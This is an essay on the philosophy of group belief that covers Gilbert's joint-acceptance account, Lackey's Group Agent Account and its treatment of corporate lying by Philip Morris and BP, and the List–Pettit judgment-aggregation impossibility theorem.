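Gilbert gave the name "rejectionists" to philosophers who hold that groups accept claims but never believe them. In one version of their argument, belief is involuntary, but groups of the kind Gilbert describes form their views by voluntary agreement, so these views are not beliefs. Wray (2001), in *Collective belief and acceptance*, adds that a group adopts such a view as a means to its goals. He argues that if we call the view a belief, groups will often look irrational, because they will seem to change their beliefs for irrelevant reasons. For example, it is sensible for the philosophy department to accept whichever claim helps to fill its places, but it would be very odd for it to change its beliefs for that purpose.

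Broncano-Berrocal reports a related point from Anthonie Meijers. A group can adopt or abandon a view for reasons unconnected with the evidence without being open to criticism, but an individual who did this with a belief would be open to criticism. Broncano-Berrocal notes that some philosophers deny this about individuals, since they think the practical value of a belief can be a good reason to hold it. This objection is a weak defence of group belief. Even if a large reward were a good reason to believe that the moon is made of cheese, hardly anyone could form the belief to collect it, whereas a committee could easily adopt the view.

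Gilbert's own answer to the point about the will is that rejectionists look at the members' wills when they should look at the group's. The members express their readiness voluntarily, but the believer is the group, which need not have willed anything. She and Pilchman give the example of six strangers in a railway compartment, one of whom says that it is far too stuffy while the others murmur their agreement. In Gilbert's view this exchange turns them into a group, so the group did not exist beforehand and could not have willed its belief. Since accepting something requires deciding for oneself to accept it, the group's attitude is not acceptance.

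The argument depends on whether a group must exist before it can accept a claim. Founders can create a club and adopt its first rule by signing a single document, and it would be odd to deny that the club adopted the rule. The passengers could likewise form a group and accept a claim together in one step. The example is meant to show that the group's attitude is not acceptance, but it also makes the attitude look less like belief. Broncano-Berrocal's list of proposed features of believers includes Laitinen's claim that nothing can be a believer with only one belief, and the group in the compartment seems to have just one.

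In another of Gilbert and Pilchman's examples, the group already exists. Trudy and Fran agree that they need to believe, as a couple, that their future is bright. This agreement doesn't yet give them the belief. After a pause Trudy says that their future is bright, and Fran agrees, which creates the second commitment that the belief requires. Raul Hakli replies that this second step needs nothing special, so a group can form a view at will. Gilbert and Pilchman answer that something might go wrong in between, such as an interruption or second thoughts. Hakli seems to be right, because a man who decides to telephone his sister may also be interrupted first, and telephoning her is still voluntary. Fran and Trudy can complete the process simply by saying the words, which a person alone cannot do.

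Gilbert has a better answer to the charge that group views do not aim at truth. Townsend quotes her example of three allied states that believe bombing a certain country will achieve their goal. Each state now wants the bombing to stop for its own private reasons, but when their delegates meet, they discuss whether bombing will work. One delegate questions it. Another says that, given the people they are up against, it may well have the opposite effect, and the others eagerly agree. The alliance gives up its belief because of what was said about the effects of bombing, although each delegate had a different motive for taking part. Gilbert treats those motives as causes of the group's belief, not as the group's reasons.

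This reply works for the alliance, but not for all of Gilbert's own cases. Roz and Mark consider no evidence at all. Whether it works for the philosophy department depends on what the members discussed, which the story doesn't specify. If they discussed Jane Smith's writing sample and test scores while each privately thought about the administration, then the department's reasons concerned her merits. If they openly discussed whom the administration would approve, the department's own reason was the wrong kind for a belief about who is most qualified.

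Townsend therefore proposes to revise the account. He objects that Gilbert's members commit themselves to believing a claim, which is different from committing themselves to its truth. A person might see that it would be good for him to believe his work is going well, and resolve to believe it, without yet believing it. Drawing on Pamela Hieronymi's view that someone forms a belief by settling a question for herself, Townsend suggests that people have a collective belief if and only if they are jointly committed to the truth of the claim. They must have settled whether p, and they are then answerable for their belief with reasons that bear on p. The alliance passes this test, but Townsend admits that Roz and Mark probably fail it. By the same standard, a poetry group that reached an interpretation by argument can believe it, but Kocourek's club does not believe that the poem is good, because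 its members only wanted to please one another.

The revision keeps the most convincing part of Gilbert's account, since people who have jointly settled a question still owe one another consistent speech. It is weakest in supposing that people can settle a question together when none of them has settled it privately. The delegates may be weighing the evidence about bombing or only acting as if they were, and a written record would look the same either way. One possible test is to ask what they would do if a general arrived with excellent evidence that the bombing was working. If they would look for a new argument and stop the bombing anyway, they were not settling the question they appeared to discuss.

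In *Belief and acceptance as features of groups* Gilbert adds that the name "collective acceptance" better suits something other than the phenomenon she describes. The poetry group could agree to suppose, for one evening, that the speaker in the poem is a ghost, and see where this leads. Nobody would then report that the group thinks the speaker is a ghost. Groups distinguish between "let's assume" and "we think", and a theory that counts both as acceptance needs a way to tell them apart. A rejectionist can recognise two kinds of acceptance, one for a short exercise and one that stands until further notice. The reply therefore shows that the rejectionist's category is too broad, but it doesn't show that the second kind of acceptance is belief.

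Her most general reply, made with Pilchman, is that philosophers worked out the distinction between belief and acceptance by thinking about individual people, and then applied it to groups. Gilbert and Pilchman see no reason to expect it to fit. They note that Plato, in the *Republic*, asked what justice is in a city and what it is in a person, and treated these as two inquiries that might inform each other. They propose to do the same with belief, calling what individuals have "belief-i" and what groups have "belief-c". It would then be misplaced to ask whether belief-c is really belief-i or acceptance-i, because it might be neither. A third inquiry could ask what the two kinds of belief have in common.

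This is a good answer to anyone who rules out group belief by definition. It applies directly to Cohen's argument that organisations cannot believe because they cannot feel, since he based his idea of belief on individuals. Gilbert and Pilchman also report two objections to that idea even for individuals. Tuomela thinks the supposed feeling is little more than the thought that the claim is true. Leslie Stevenson observes that a widow may strongly feel that her husband is in the house while knowing that he is dead, and this feeling is not a belief. Gilbert's account requires no such feeling from the group or its members, since the members may all think the claim is false. It does require that the members can express readiness and owe things to one another. Whether only conscious beings can do this, or AI agents could too, is a separate question.

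The reply about method does not establish that groups believe anything. If belief-c and belief-i have too little in common, they are different things that share a name, and a rejectionist could agree with everything Gilbert says about groups but still call what she describes acceptance. Wray (2003), in *What Really Divides Gilbert and the Rejectionists?*, concludes that the two sides still disagree about which background assumptions an account of group belief may make. Gilbert treats everyday ascriptions as evidence that a theory of belief must respect, while rejectionists start from a theory of belief and are prepared to correct what people say. Her reply about the alliance comes closest to resolving this disagreement, because it shows a group treating its view as one that evidence could overturn, which any theory should count as a mark of belief.

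Faria takes the rejectionist line on cases like the department's, as with BlueBird, and so keeps correlativism intact. Kocourek thinks that each member of the poetry club has individually accepted that the poem is good, deciding for practical reasons to treat it as such, so the club needs no attitude of its own. But someone who accepts a claim on her own account may stop without consulting anyone, and the rebuke suggests that the club's members may not. Even if Gilbert is wrong to call the club's attitude belief, she appears to be right that it belongs to the members together.

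### Groups that never agreed on anything

The stuffy compartment is an easy case for Gilbert because somebody spoke. Broncano-Berrocal considers passengers who all believe that their train is going to London but have said nothing to one another. We would naturally say that the passengers believe this, though they have made no commitment. If one passenger announces that the train is going to Bristol, the others will probably correct him, but they can't accuse him of letting them down.

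Gilbert could say that this sentence is only about the passengers one by one. Kocourek objects that she defends her account by appealing to what people ordinarily say, so she can't dismiss inconvenient sentences as figurative unless she has an independent way to tell which ones are. The difference between correcting and rebuking seems to offer one, since we can observe it without assuming her theory. But if only some ascriptions pass this test, her account explains one kind of group belief, and the others need a different explanation.

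Unspoken background beliefs are a harder case, because they occur in groups that do make joint commitments. The members of the poetry group presumably believe that the pages in front of them contain the whole poem, though nobody has said so. If they discovered that the last page was missing, they would say "We thought we had all of it", which sounds as much like a report of a group belief as anything they say about the poet's father. Gilbert might reply that they expressed their readiness by carrying on with the discussion. But a group takes countless things for granted in any conversation, and if this reply is right, its members are jointly committed to all of them without having noticed. A summative account with a common-knowledge condition handles the case more easily, because everyone believed that the poem was complete and could see that the others did too.

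Crowds involve even less agreement. One of Broncano-Berrocal's examples from the internet is a mob that believes it is punishing its victim for doing something wrong. The people in a mob may have arrived separately, and any of them can leave without the others' permission. A chant could perhaps count as an open expression of readiness, but many of those present will not have joined in, and it would be far-fetched to say that they owe the rest their agreement.

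Two of Kocourek's examples involve well-organised groups. In one, some members of a government are sure that an enemy will attack, the others are sure that it won't, and they compromise on a moderate sum for the army. An observer might say that the government believes an attack is somewhat likely, although no member believes or accepts this. Gilbert's account could cover the case if the members had also agreed on a statement calling an attack possible, but they agree only on the money.

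The other concerns a police chief who has just learned of a crime from an outside source. The criminals hear of it and say, "The police know about us." They have good reason to run, although the chief has told no one. He has not yet spoken for the force, so even a standing commitment to follow his word would not yet apply. Tuomela might count the chief as the operative member for such matters, but he would still have to explain how one man who has said nothing can jointly accept anything. A functionalist can say more simply that the police know because the information has reached the person who decides where they go next.

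## A tobacco company whose board denies what its members believe

On Gilbert's account, a group can believe something that all its members think is false. Jennifer Lackey's main objection is that some lies would therefore count as sincere statements. In her example, adapted from real events, the directors of the cigarette maker Philip Morris know the evidence that smoking is addictive and causes lung cancer and heart disease, and all of them believe it. Because so much money is at stake, they jointly agree that the company's official position is that smoking is neither highly addictive nor harmful to health. The company then publishes this claim in all its advertising.

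Most people would say that the company is lying. On Lackey's definition, a group lies to an audience when:

1. the group states to the audience that p,
2. the group believes that p is false, and
3. in stating that p, the group intends to deceive the audience about whether p.

The advertisements satisfy the first condition, and the directors' plan satisfies the third. But on the joint-acceptance account, a company believes whatever its directors have jointly committed to upholding. These directors have committed to the claim that smoking is harmless, so the second condition fails and the company is sincere. In a review of Lackey's *The Epistemology of Groups* that shares the book's title, Dunn finds this objection compelling and agrees with her that the account makes group belief too voluntary. If a board can adopt beliefs by agreement, it can avoid lying by first agreeing to believe whatever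 it wants to say.

Lackey's second example concerns the dispersants BP sprayed on the oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. Environmental groups criticised them as toxic. BP's executives meet and jointly accept that the dispersants are safe, then announce this through the major media. The executives do not care whether it is true and only want to protect the company's money and reputation. Lackey calls the announcement "group bullshit", using the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that disregards the truth. It may not be a lie, because the executives need not think the dispersants are dangerous. On the joint-acceptance account, it is a sincere statement of belief, though it hardly seems to be one.

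Lackey cares about these verdicts because companies often try to choose who takes the blame. Hyska (2023), in *On Group Lies and Lying to Oneself*, recalls two of Lackey's examples. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests for years and blamed "a couple of software engineers". National Semiconductor, which had failed to test chips it sold to the US Defense Department, took all the blame as a company and denied that any employee was at fault. Lackey wants an account of group belief that doesn't let the guilty choose whether the group or its members take the blame.

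### The Group Agent Account

Her alternative makes a group's beliefs depend on what its members believe, which they can't change by taking a vote. On the Group Agent Account, a group believes that p if and only if:

1. a significant percentage of its operative members believe that p, and
2. the bases of those members' beliefs, put together, do not form a substantively incoherent set.

The first condition settles both examples. Philip Morris's directors are its operative members and all believe that smoking is dangerous, so the company believes this too, and its advertisements are lies. If BP's executives have no opinion on whether the dispersants are safe, BP has none either. The account entails correlativism and is therefore summative, although Dunn notes that Lackey often places it between summative and non-summative views. As on the simple summative account, group belief requires experience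 only if individual belief does.

Lackey treats a group's statements differently from its beliefs, because people can authorise a spokesperson to speak for them but can't authorise anyone to believe things for them. She therefore thinks a group can assert something that no member asserts.

The second condition concerns the members' bases for their belief, meaning their reasons, evidence and motives. Lackey supports it with the example of an English department whose members all agree that Sarah Peters is the best candidate for a job. Half of them think so because they consider her highly qualified. The other half want to ruin the department and think she is so poorly qualified that she will lower its ranking. If an excellent reference for her arrives, it supports the first half's belief and undermines the second half's, so it is unclear whether the department has more or less reason for its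 view. The department also could not use the belief to make plans, because the two halves' reasons call for different plans. Lackey concludes that the members' agreement does not make this a belief of the department.

Broncano-Berrocal reports Aidan McGlynn's simpler diagnosis that the two halves mean different things by "best". One half believes that Peters would do the department the most good, and the other believes that she would do it the most harm. If so, they don't share a belief, so the first condition already fails and the case gives no reason to add a second.

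Broncano-Berrocal offers a counterexample to the second condition that avoids this ambiguity. A teacher draws an equilateral triangle and gives three students protractors. The students work out that a triangle with equal angles must have equal sides. The first measures every angle as 60 degrees, the second misreads his protractor and gets 61, and the third has a faulty protractor and gets 62. Each tells the others only that the angles are equal, so they all believe that the triangle is equilateral. But their measurements contradict one another, so on Lackey's account the group does not believe it. If the students then measure the sides correctly with a ruler, the account implies that the group has acquired a new belief. It seems more accurate to say that the group has found further evidence for a belief it already had.

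Lackey could reply that she means to exclude only "wildly conflicting" bases, and that errors of one or two degrees are too small to count. Nagel (2023), in *New frontiers in epistemic evaluation*, gives an example this reply doesn't cover. The members of an anti-vaccination group all believe that a certain vaccine does not prevent serious illness. Half of them think the disease is serious but that the manufacturer faked its data and is selling overpriced salt water. The other half think the disease is mild, and some may even grant that the vaccine prevents it. Yet their shared belief explains much of what the group does. The group concludes that public spending on the vaccine is a waste, and a member who denied the claim could expect the others to throw her out.

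Nagel suggests that the group has the belief but holds it irrationally. An individual may also support a belief with incompatible reasons that she never considers together. New evidence might then count both for and against what she believes, but we would still say that she believes it. A functionalist or an interpretationist would agree with Nagel about the group, since the belief guides the group's conduct and can be used to predict it, whatever the members' reasons are.

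Dunn adds that the difficulties Lackey describes can arise without incoherence. He imagines national security advisers who all believe that a foreign country is unlikely to collapse into chaos. Some rely mainly on economic indicators and others on political ones, and both currently look good. These bases are compatible, so the advisers pass Lackey's test. But if the economy worsens while politics stays calm, the effect on their shared belief is as unclear as it was with the reference for Peters. The advisers' reasons also call for different contingency plans. If Lackey denies that these advisers have a group belief, she must also deny that most groups have one, since members seldom believe the same thing for exactly the same reasons. It seems better to drop the second condition, or to use it only to decide whether a group's belief is rational. Her objection from lies would still hold, because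 it depends only on the first condition.

### Packing the board with believers

The first condition doesn't require unanimity. For example, Lackey thinks an academic department can believe something even if one member is sceptical. Nagel points out that Philip Morris could take advantage of this. The directors could enlarge the board and fill the new seats with people who believe smoking is harmless, until the directors who know it is harmful are as outnumbered as the one sceptic in the department. If too many of the old directors still remained, the company could offer some of them bonuses to step down.

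On the Group Agent Account, Philip Morris would then believe that smoking is harmless, and Nagel thinks there is a case for saying so. The company might no longer be lying, but it would be no less responsible, because it would have deliberately made itself believe what it once knew was false. Nagel therefore doubts Lackey's strategy of inferring what groups believe from judgements about their responsibility. Such judgements may be a poor guide to belief if a group can change its belief completely and remain about as responsible as before.

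Nagel is right about responsibility in general, since people and companies are often responsible for harm they did not foresee. She cites Richard Pettigrew's variant of the case, in which the board sets up procedures to make sure it never reaches a view on whether tobacco is harmful, which lawyers call wilful blindness. Pettigrew says the company is still liable because its procedures cannot give it the beliefs it needs to keep its customers safe.

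But Lackey can base her objection on the narrower judgement that the company lied, and changing the board does affect that judgement. If a newly appointed director sincerely tells a reporter that cigarettes are harmless, he is wrong and perhaps inexcusably ignorant, but he isn't lying, and it is at least doubtful that the company is. In the original case, the directors' agreement did not change what any of them believed about smoking. So judgements about lying, unlike judgements about responsibility, seem to depend on what the members believe.

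Liam Kofi Bright questions how much lying matters here. He imagines a company whose directors take a pill that makes them believe their own propaganda, and another whose directors come to believe theirs through a charm cast by Anansi, the trickster of West African folklore. Both companies arrive at their views by the same bad methods as before, and Bright thinks regulators should try to change those methods whether or not the company is sincere. In a July 2020 discussion recorded on the University of Kent's *94th Joint Session of the Mind Association and Aristotelian Society* page, Kian Mintz-Woo replied that people who take such a pill to escape blame are culpable for taking it, and that we often judge people partly by what they believed, as criminal courts do. Bright's proposal could improve regulation, but it leaves open what Philip Morris believes.

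Hyska describes a way for a company to mislead the public without changing anyone's beliefs. A reporter asks a drug company's spokeswoman whether its slow-release opioid is safe if someone crushes the pill. She has the authority to answer but doesn't know what the directors think, so she guesses that they consider it safe and says that it is. Most of them know from confidential tests that crushing the pill increases the risk of overdose. On Lackey's account, the company has stated something that it believes is false. But if a group intends only what its members intend, the company did not intend to deceive anyone, so it did not lie.

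Hyska then supposes that a scheming executive kept the spokeswoman uninformed for this purpose. To count the statement as a lie, Lackey would need to say that a group can intend something that few or none of its members intend. This fits badly with her reason for tying group belief to members' beliefs. She argued that nobody can believe on someone else's behalf, but the same is true of intending.

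Packing the board works because the Group Agent Account counts only the operative members. Simion (2022), in *Review of ‘The Epistemology of Groups’, Jennifer Lackey*, gives a different reason to doubt that restriction. In the imaginary country of Darmania, nearly everyone believes in witches, and only the king and his three ministers know there are none. If those four are the operative members, then on Lackey's account the Darmanians believe there are no witches, which sounds plainly false. A defender can reply that "the Darmanians" refers to the whole population, all of whom count as operative. This is plausible, but Simion thinks she could construct similar cases about a philosophy department.

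### Directors who secretly think smoking is safe

*The Group Agent Account and the Pluralistic Ignorance Problem* (2025) presents a version of the Philip Morris case in which the company is not lying, according to Lackey's own account. The directors review the research and tell one another that it shows smoking is dangerous. Since admitting this would be ruinous, they decide to deny it in public. But each director secretly distrusts the science and thinks smoking is safe because people have done it for years. Each hides this for fear of being sacked and believes the others accept the research.

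The directors are in a state of pluralistic ignorance, like Gilbert's Zuni, but here it also affects whether they are lying. They all believe that smoking is safe, and for the same reason, so both of Lackey's conditions hold and the board believes it too. Its public denials that smoking is harmful therefore match its belief and are not lies.

Lackey cannot easily accept this result, because she holds that a group's beliefs must be able to play a part in its deliberations. The directors' secret belief can't play a part in the board's deliberations, since none of them dares to mention it. Suppose they tell the company's senior managers that they accept the research but must lie about it to protect the business, and then take precautions against leaks. The belief that smoking is dangerous makes sense of both actions. If the board believed smoking was safe, it would have no reason to warn its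 managers about a lie or to keep the conversation secret. For the same reason, a functionalist would say that the board believes smoking is dangerous, although no director does.

A defender of Lackey could accept that the company does not lie and still blame the directors, since each of them thinks he is helping to deceive the public. But a board that decides in a meeting to lie and then publishes the planned statement seems to be lying as clearly as the board in the original case. On a summative account with a common-knowledge requirement, the board would not believe that smoking is safe, because no director knows that the others think so. But it would not believe that smoking is dangerous either, so the second condition for a lie would still fail. Any account that entails correlativism has this difficulty, because no director believes that smoking is dangerous.

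The philosopher Alexander Bird reached a similar conclusion using Hans Christian Andersen's story *The Emperor's New Clothes*. In Bird's telling, everyone can see a birthmark on the naked Emperor's shoulder, but they all act as if they did not know. Bird thinks it would be wrong to say the crowd believes the Emperor has a birthmark, because the belief has no social effects. The belief lacks such effects only while everyone keeps up the pretence. When a child in Andersen's story says that the Emperor has nothing on, the crowd soon agrees, because people could already see that he was naked. The tobacco directors' private opinions might also affect what the board does one day, for example if one of them confessed and the others felt relieved, but that is different from already guiding it.

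*The Group Agent Account and the Pluralistic Ignorance Problem* also includes a case about a jury, which extends Jessica Brown's argument that beliefs should fit the world. All the jurors believe that the defendant is guilty, but only because of racial prejudice that each is ashamed to reveal. They examine the evidence scrupulously, find that it overwhelmingly favours the defendant, who is innocent, and vote unanimously to acquit. On Lackey's account, the jury believes that the defendant is guilty, and its belief does not respond to the evidence. This seems unfair to the jury, which handled the evidence very well even though its members did not.

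The jury case is less clear than the tobacco directors' case, because a verdict of not guilty means that the prosecution has failed to prove its case. A prejudiced juror can sincerely believe that it has failed and also believe that the defendant did it. If the jury believes only that the evidence falls short, its members share that belief. The jury would believe that the defendant is innocent only if its members said more in the jury room than the verdict requires.

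Lackey discusses another jury, which has to ignore reliable hearsay because the judge has excluded it. The admitted evidence justifies the jury in believing that the defendant is innocent, but no juror is justified in believing this, because they all know about the hearsay. Lackey thinks that the jury's justification is legal rather than epistemic, meaning that it does not bear on whether the defendant is innocent. Simion argues instead that rules about evidence are part of what makes a group of people a jury, so the same twelve people can be justified as "the jury" but not as "the jurors". This would help to explain why a jury can deserve praise when its members do not. But this disagreement is about what a jury is justified in believing, and a group could conceivably be justified in believing something that it does not believe.

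### Counting what members say instead

An obvious repair is to count what the directors say they believe. On the Group Agent Account with Open Expression, a group believes that p if and only if a significant percentage of its operative members openly express the belief that p, and their bases are not substantively incoherent. This account gives the right answer about the secretly sceptical board, because the directors tell one another that smoking is dangerous. It also agrees with Lackey's verdict on the original case if, as seems likely, those directors discussed the evidence before agreeing to deny it.

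The revised account gives the wrong answer about the oil company. Suppose BP's executives tell one another that the dispersants are safe, while each can guess that the others are saying it only to win the dispute with the environmental groups. They have all openly expressed the belief, so the revised account implies that BP believes the dispersants are safe. But BP is still bullshitting, and Lackey introduced her account partly to avoid such results.

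The next proposal counts only sincere expressions of belief. This handles the case of the BP executives but leaves out beliefs that nobody bothers to state. A group of mathematicians presumably believes that 2 + 2 = 4 even if nobody has said so at a meeting, and the belief helps explain how they reason together. Lackey's original account can accommodate such unstated beliefs. The proposal also solves only half the problem of the secretly sceptical directors. They were insincere when they said that smoking is dangerous, so the board does not believe it, and the company is still not lying.

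A third proposal counts what members accept, whether or not they believe it. The sceptical directors accept in their deliberations that smoking is dangerous, so on this view the board believes it. But people can accept things at will, so a board could again avoid lying by choosing what to accept. Acceptance-based accounts also have trouble with unspoken background beliefs. Because this proposal doesn't require any member to believe what the group believes, it gives up the summative approach it was meant to save.

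### Is the board wrong about its own beliefs?

A summativist can instead keep the account as it is and say that the board lacks self-knowledge. On this view, the board believes that smoking is safe but mistakenly thinks it believes the opposite. People are sometimes wrong about their own beliefs too. A man may sincerely say he trusts his business partner but check every figure the partner gives him.

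Hyska shows that Lackey's account makes such mistakes especially easy for groups. To find out whether I believe that grass is green, I normally think about grass rather than about myself. On the Group Agent Account, a group finds out whether grass is green by having its members look at lawns, but it finds out whether it believes this by having them think about one another, which can go wrong even if they are right about the grass. Hyska does not regard this as an objection in itself. She thinks it could even explain how a group can lie to itself and successfully deceive itself about its own beliefs.

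*The Group Agent Account and the Pluralistic Ignorance Problem* argues that the self-knowledge reply has a consequence that is hard to accept. Groups seem able to examine their own beliefs and ask whether they have good reasons for them, which the philosopher Tyler Burge calls critical reasoning. For instance, a board may ask whether it decided to lie because it believed that smoking is dangerous. According to Burge, critical reasoners can't easily be wrong about which belief they are examining. So if the directors are wrong about what the board believes, they only seem, to themselves and everyone else, to be reasoning critically. Lackey must either accept this or give up her account.

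This dilemma isn't decisive, because Burge's claim is about individuals. Lackey could say that groups differ from individuals in this respect, and that a board whose members hide their opinions from one another does reason badly about itself. The more serious problem with the reply is that the board does nothing to show that it believes smoking is safe. It plans its lie, warns its managers and guards against leaks on the assumption that smoking is dangerous. The man who checks his partner's figures, by contrast, shows his distrust by checking them, which is why we think he is wrong about himself.

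Broncano-Berrocal's story of the obnoxious chief executive doesn't count against this. The shareholder in the story was asking about private opinions, but anyone who asks whether Philip Morris lied wants to know which view the company acted on.

### What joint-acceptance theorists can say about lies

Gilbert's account handles the secretly sceptical board well, because the directors openly agreed among themselves that smoking is dangerous. The original Philip Morris case is harder for her. A defender could reply that those directors made two commitments, first to believe that smoking is dangerous and then to tell the public that it is safe. Jeroen de Ridder, in *Group belief reconceived* (2022), sides with Lackey in rejecting this reply. The directors could have adopted the official position without any earlier joint commitment, and the fact that they all believed the same thing is not a joint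 commitment. A company that is bullshitting may have no earlier view at all.

A better reply may be that the directors never jointly committed themselves to believing that smoking is safe. Gilbert uses rebuke as evidence for the poetry group's belief, and the same test can be applied to the directors. If one of them said in the boardroom that cigarettes kill people, his colleagues would probably agree or tell him to keep his voice down. They would accuse him of breaking their agreement only if he said it to a reporter. So the agreement seems to cover what they say in public, and a commitment to tell the public something is not a commitment to believe it. The test gives the same result for BP if its executives can admit to one another that they don't know whether the dispersants are safe. But Lackey could change the story so that the directors must keep up the pretence in private too, and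 Gilbert would then have to say that the company believes smoking is safe.

In the University of Kent discussion, the philosopher Bill Wringe suggested another reply, that a group might believe what its members jointly accept unless its behaviour makes more sense if it believes the opposite. Wringe mentioned that Philip Morris sought out studies that would make the evidence less clear and lobbied the American Medical Association. Both actions make more sense if the company believed that smoking was harmful. Lackey answered that good liars can behave exactly like people who believe what they say. She also pointed out that people don't always act on their beliefs. She believes that scuba diving is safe and lets her daughter take lessons, but is sometimes too frightened to dive herself.

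Her answer is right about public behaviour, since a competent liar will not contradict himself in front of the people he is deceiving. It is less convincing about what a company does in private, such as which risks it insures against or which studies it withholds, because a liar has to keep track of the truth to know what to hide. If a company made no use anywhere of the fact that smoking is dangerous, the only grounds for calling it a liar would be what its directors privately thought. Lackey would still say that it was lying, but on Wringe's proposal it would not be.

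De Ridder's own solution is to add a condition to Gilbert's account. On his version, a group believes that p if and only if:

1. its operative members are jointly committed to believing that p as a body, and
2. each of them believes that the procedure they used to form the commitment is reliable, meaning that it is likely to lead to the truth.

The directors of Philip Morris know that choosing a position to protect profits is not a reliable way to find out whether smoking is dangerous, and BP's executives know the same about their dispersants, so neither company believes its official position. But because the second condition requires only that members think their procedure is reliable, a group can form a belief through wishful thinking, as long as its members don't realise they are doing so. The condition also makes group belief less voluntary, since members can't decide to think a procedure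 is reliable.

De Ridder considers a board that tries to avoid the condition. The directors have excellent evidence that smoking increases the risk of heart disease, but they agree to defer to a respected academic who doubts it. They think he is generally reliable. De Ridder replies that the result depends on whether they think deferring to him is reliable on this question. If they think their own evidence is better, they don't, and the board does not acquire his doubts. If they think he knows better, the board comes to share his doubts, and most of the directors probably will too.

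This solution gives up much of what made Gilbert's account distinctive, since de Ridder accepts that groups will less often believe what their members do not. Members who think that the group's procedure is reliable have good reason to adopt its result as their own view. A dissenter can still think that the procedure went wrong this time by bad luck, or find herself unable to believe the result. The philosophy department that chose Jane Smith to please the administration would fail de Ridder's test, unless its members thought that pleasing the administration was a reliable way to identify the best candidate.

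De Ridder's condition also fails in the case of the secretly sceptical directors, which Gilbert's original account handles correctly. The directors agree that smoking is dangerous after reviewing research that each of them privately considers untrustworthy, so none of them thinks the procedure is reliable. On his version, the board doesn't believe that smoking is dangerous, and its denials are not lies. His condition is not summative, but it still makes the group's belief depend on what the directors privately think, so it gives the wrong result when they hide their views from one another.

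Dunn points out that a non-summative account needs no such condition if it doesn't let members choose the group's belief. Lackey also applies her objection to groups that vote on premises and derive their conclusions by logic, but a group whose charter fixes that procedure cannot simply decide to believe the claims in its advertising.

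## A three-member panel that votes on linked questions

Suppose that under a university's rules, a lecturer gets tenure, a permanent post, if and only if both her teaching and her research are good enough. A panel of three has to judge a candidate. Let p be the claim that her teaching is good enough and q the claim that her research is good enough. Member 1 believes both p and q. Member 2 believes p but thinks her research is not good enough, and member 3 believes q but thinks her teaching is not good enough.

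| | p (teaching) | q (research) | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Member 2 | yes | no | no |
| Member 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The majority's opinions are inconsistent, even though each member's are consistent. Two of the three members accept p, two accept q, and two deny "p and q". This can happen because only member 1 belongs to both the majority for p and the majority for q.

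The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager noticed the problem in courts. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, retell their example of three judges hearing a claim for breach of contract. The defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and he broke it. If the judges' opinions follow the pattern in the table, the defendant wins if the court counts votes on liability but loses if it counts votes on each issue. Pettit's *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003) gives another of Kornhauser and Sager's cases, with "or" in place of "and". A convicted man should get a retrial if the court heard inadmissible evidence or if someone forced him to confess. One judge believes only that the evidence was inadmissible, another believes only that the confession was forced, and the third believes neither. Two of the three therefore favor a retrial, but a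 majority rejects each ground for it.

The tenure panel has to write to the candidate, and it can't tell her that her teaching and research are both good enough and also that one of them isn't. The same inconsistency would do no harm in an opinion poll, since nobody expects a sample of strangers to have a coherent outlook.

### The impossibility theorem

It is tempting to blame majority voting, but List and Pettit proved that a large family of other rules has the same defect. They consider a group of n members, where n is at least 2, and a set X of claims that includes p, q, p ∧ q and ¬(p ∧ q). The symbol ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". Φᵢ is the set of claims in X that member i accepts. A rule F takes all the members' sets and produces Φ, the set of claims that the group accepts:

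F(Φ₁, Φ₂, …, Φₙ) = Φ

List and Pettit assume that each member's set is rational in three ways, and they require the same of the group's set.

- It is complete: for every claim in X, it contains either the claim or its negation.
- It is consistent: it never contains both a claim and its negation.
- It is deductively closed: it contains every claim in X that follows logically from the claims it contains.

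They also place three conditions on the rule.

- Universal domain: F produces a result for every possible combination of rational sets that the members might hold, however much they disagree.
- Anonymity: swapping opinions between members makes no difference to the result. In symbols, F(Φ₁, …, Φₙ) = F(Φσ(1), …, Φσ(n)) for every reordering σ of the members.
- Systematicity: F treats all claims alike, and the group's response to a claim depends only on which members accept that claim. In symbols, there is a single function f such that, for every claim φ in X and every combination of opinions, φ ∈ Φ if and only if f(δ₁(φ), …, δₙ(φ)) = 1. Here δᵢ(φ) is 1 if member i accepts φ and 0 otherwise.

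According to the theorem, no rule that satisfies universal domain, anonymity and systematicity always produces a set of group judgments that is complete, consistent and deductively closed.

The tenure panel shows why. Under systematicity, the group's response to a claim depends only on who accepts it, and under anonymity it can't matter who those people are. So only the number of supporters can matter. In the table, p and q each have two supporters, and so does ¬(p ∧ q) (members 2 and 3). The rule must therefore accept all three claims or none.

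- If it accepts all three, deductive closure requires it to accept p ∧ q as well, which contradicts ¬(p ∧ q).
- If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept p ∧ q, because it has not accepted ¬(p ∧ q). But p follows from p ∧ q, so deductive closure requires it to accept p, which it has not done.

List and Pettit extend the proof to larger groups with an odd number of members by adding people in pairs, one who accepts both p and q and one who rejects both. Each pair adds one supporter to p, one to q and one to ¬(p ∧ q), so the three claims still have equal support. For groups with an even number of members, they choose opinions so that half the group accepts p ∧ q and half accepts its negation. The rule must then accept both, which violates consistency, or neither, which violates completeness.

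The argument doesn't depend on majority voting, so rules that require two thirds of the votes or unanimity fail too. The theorem implies that a group can't rely on any rule of this kind to keep its views both complete and coherent. It doesn't imply that groups contradict themselves often, since many combinations of opinions cause no trouble.

### What a panel can give up

To avoid the theorem's conclusion, a group has to relax a condition on the rule or accept less than full rationality. It could give up universal domain and hope that discussion brings its members closer together. They need to agree only enough that they can be lined up so that, for every claim, everyone who accepts it is on one side of everyone who rejects it. With an odd number of members, the majority view on each claim is then the middle member's view, and that member's views are consistent. If member 3 came to think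 that the research was weak as well, the panel would run from lenient to strict, and the majority would agree with member 2 about everything. But discussion isn't guaranteed to produce such an ordering.

Giving up anonymity means giving someone special authority. If the panel adopts whatever its chair thinks, its views will be as coherent as hers, but they will just be her views. A more realistic rule lets the chair decide only when the majorities conflict. List and Pettit think company directors have roughly this power, unless the shareholders revolt.

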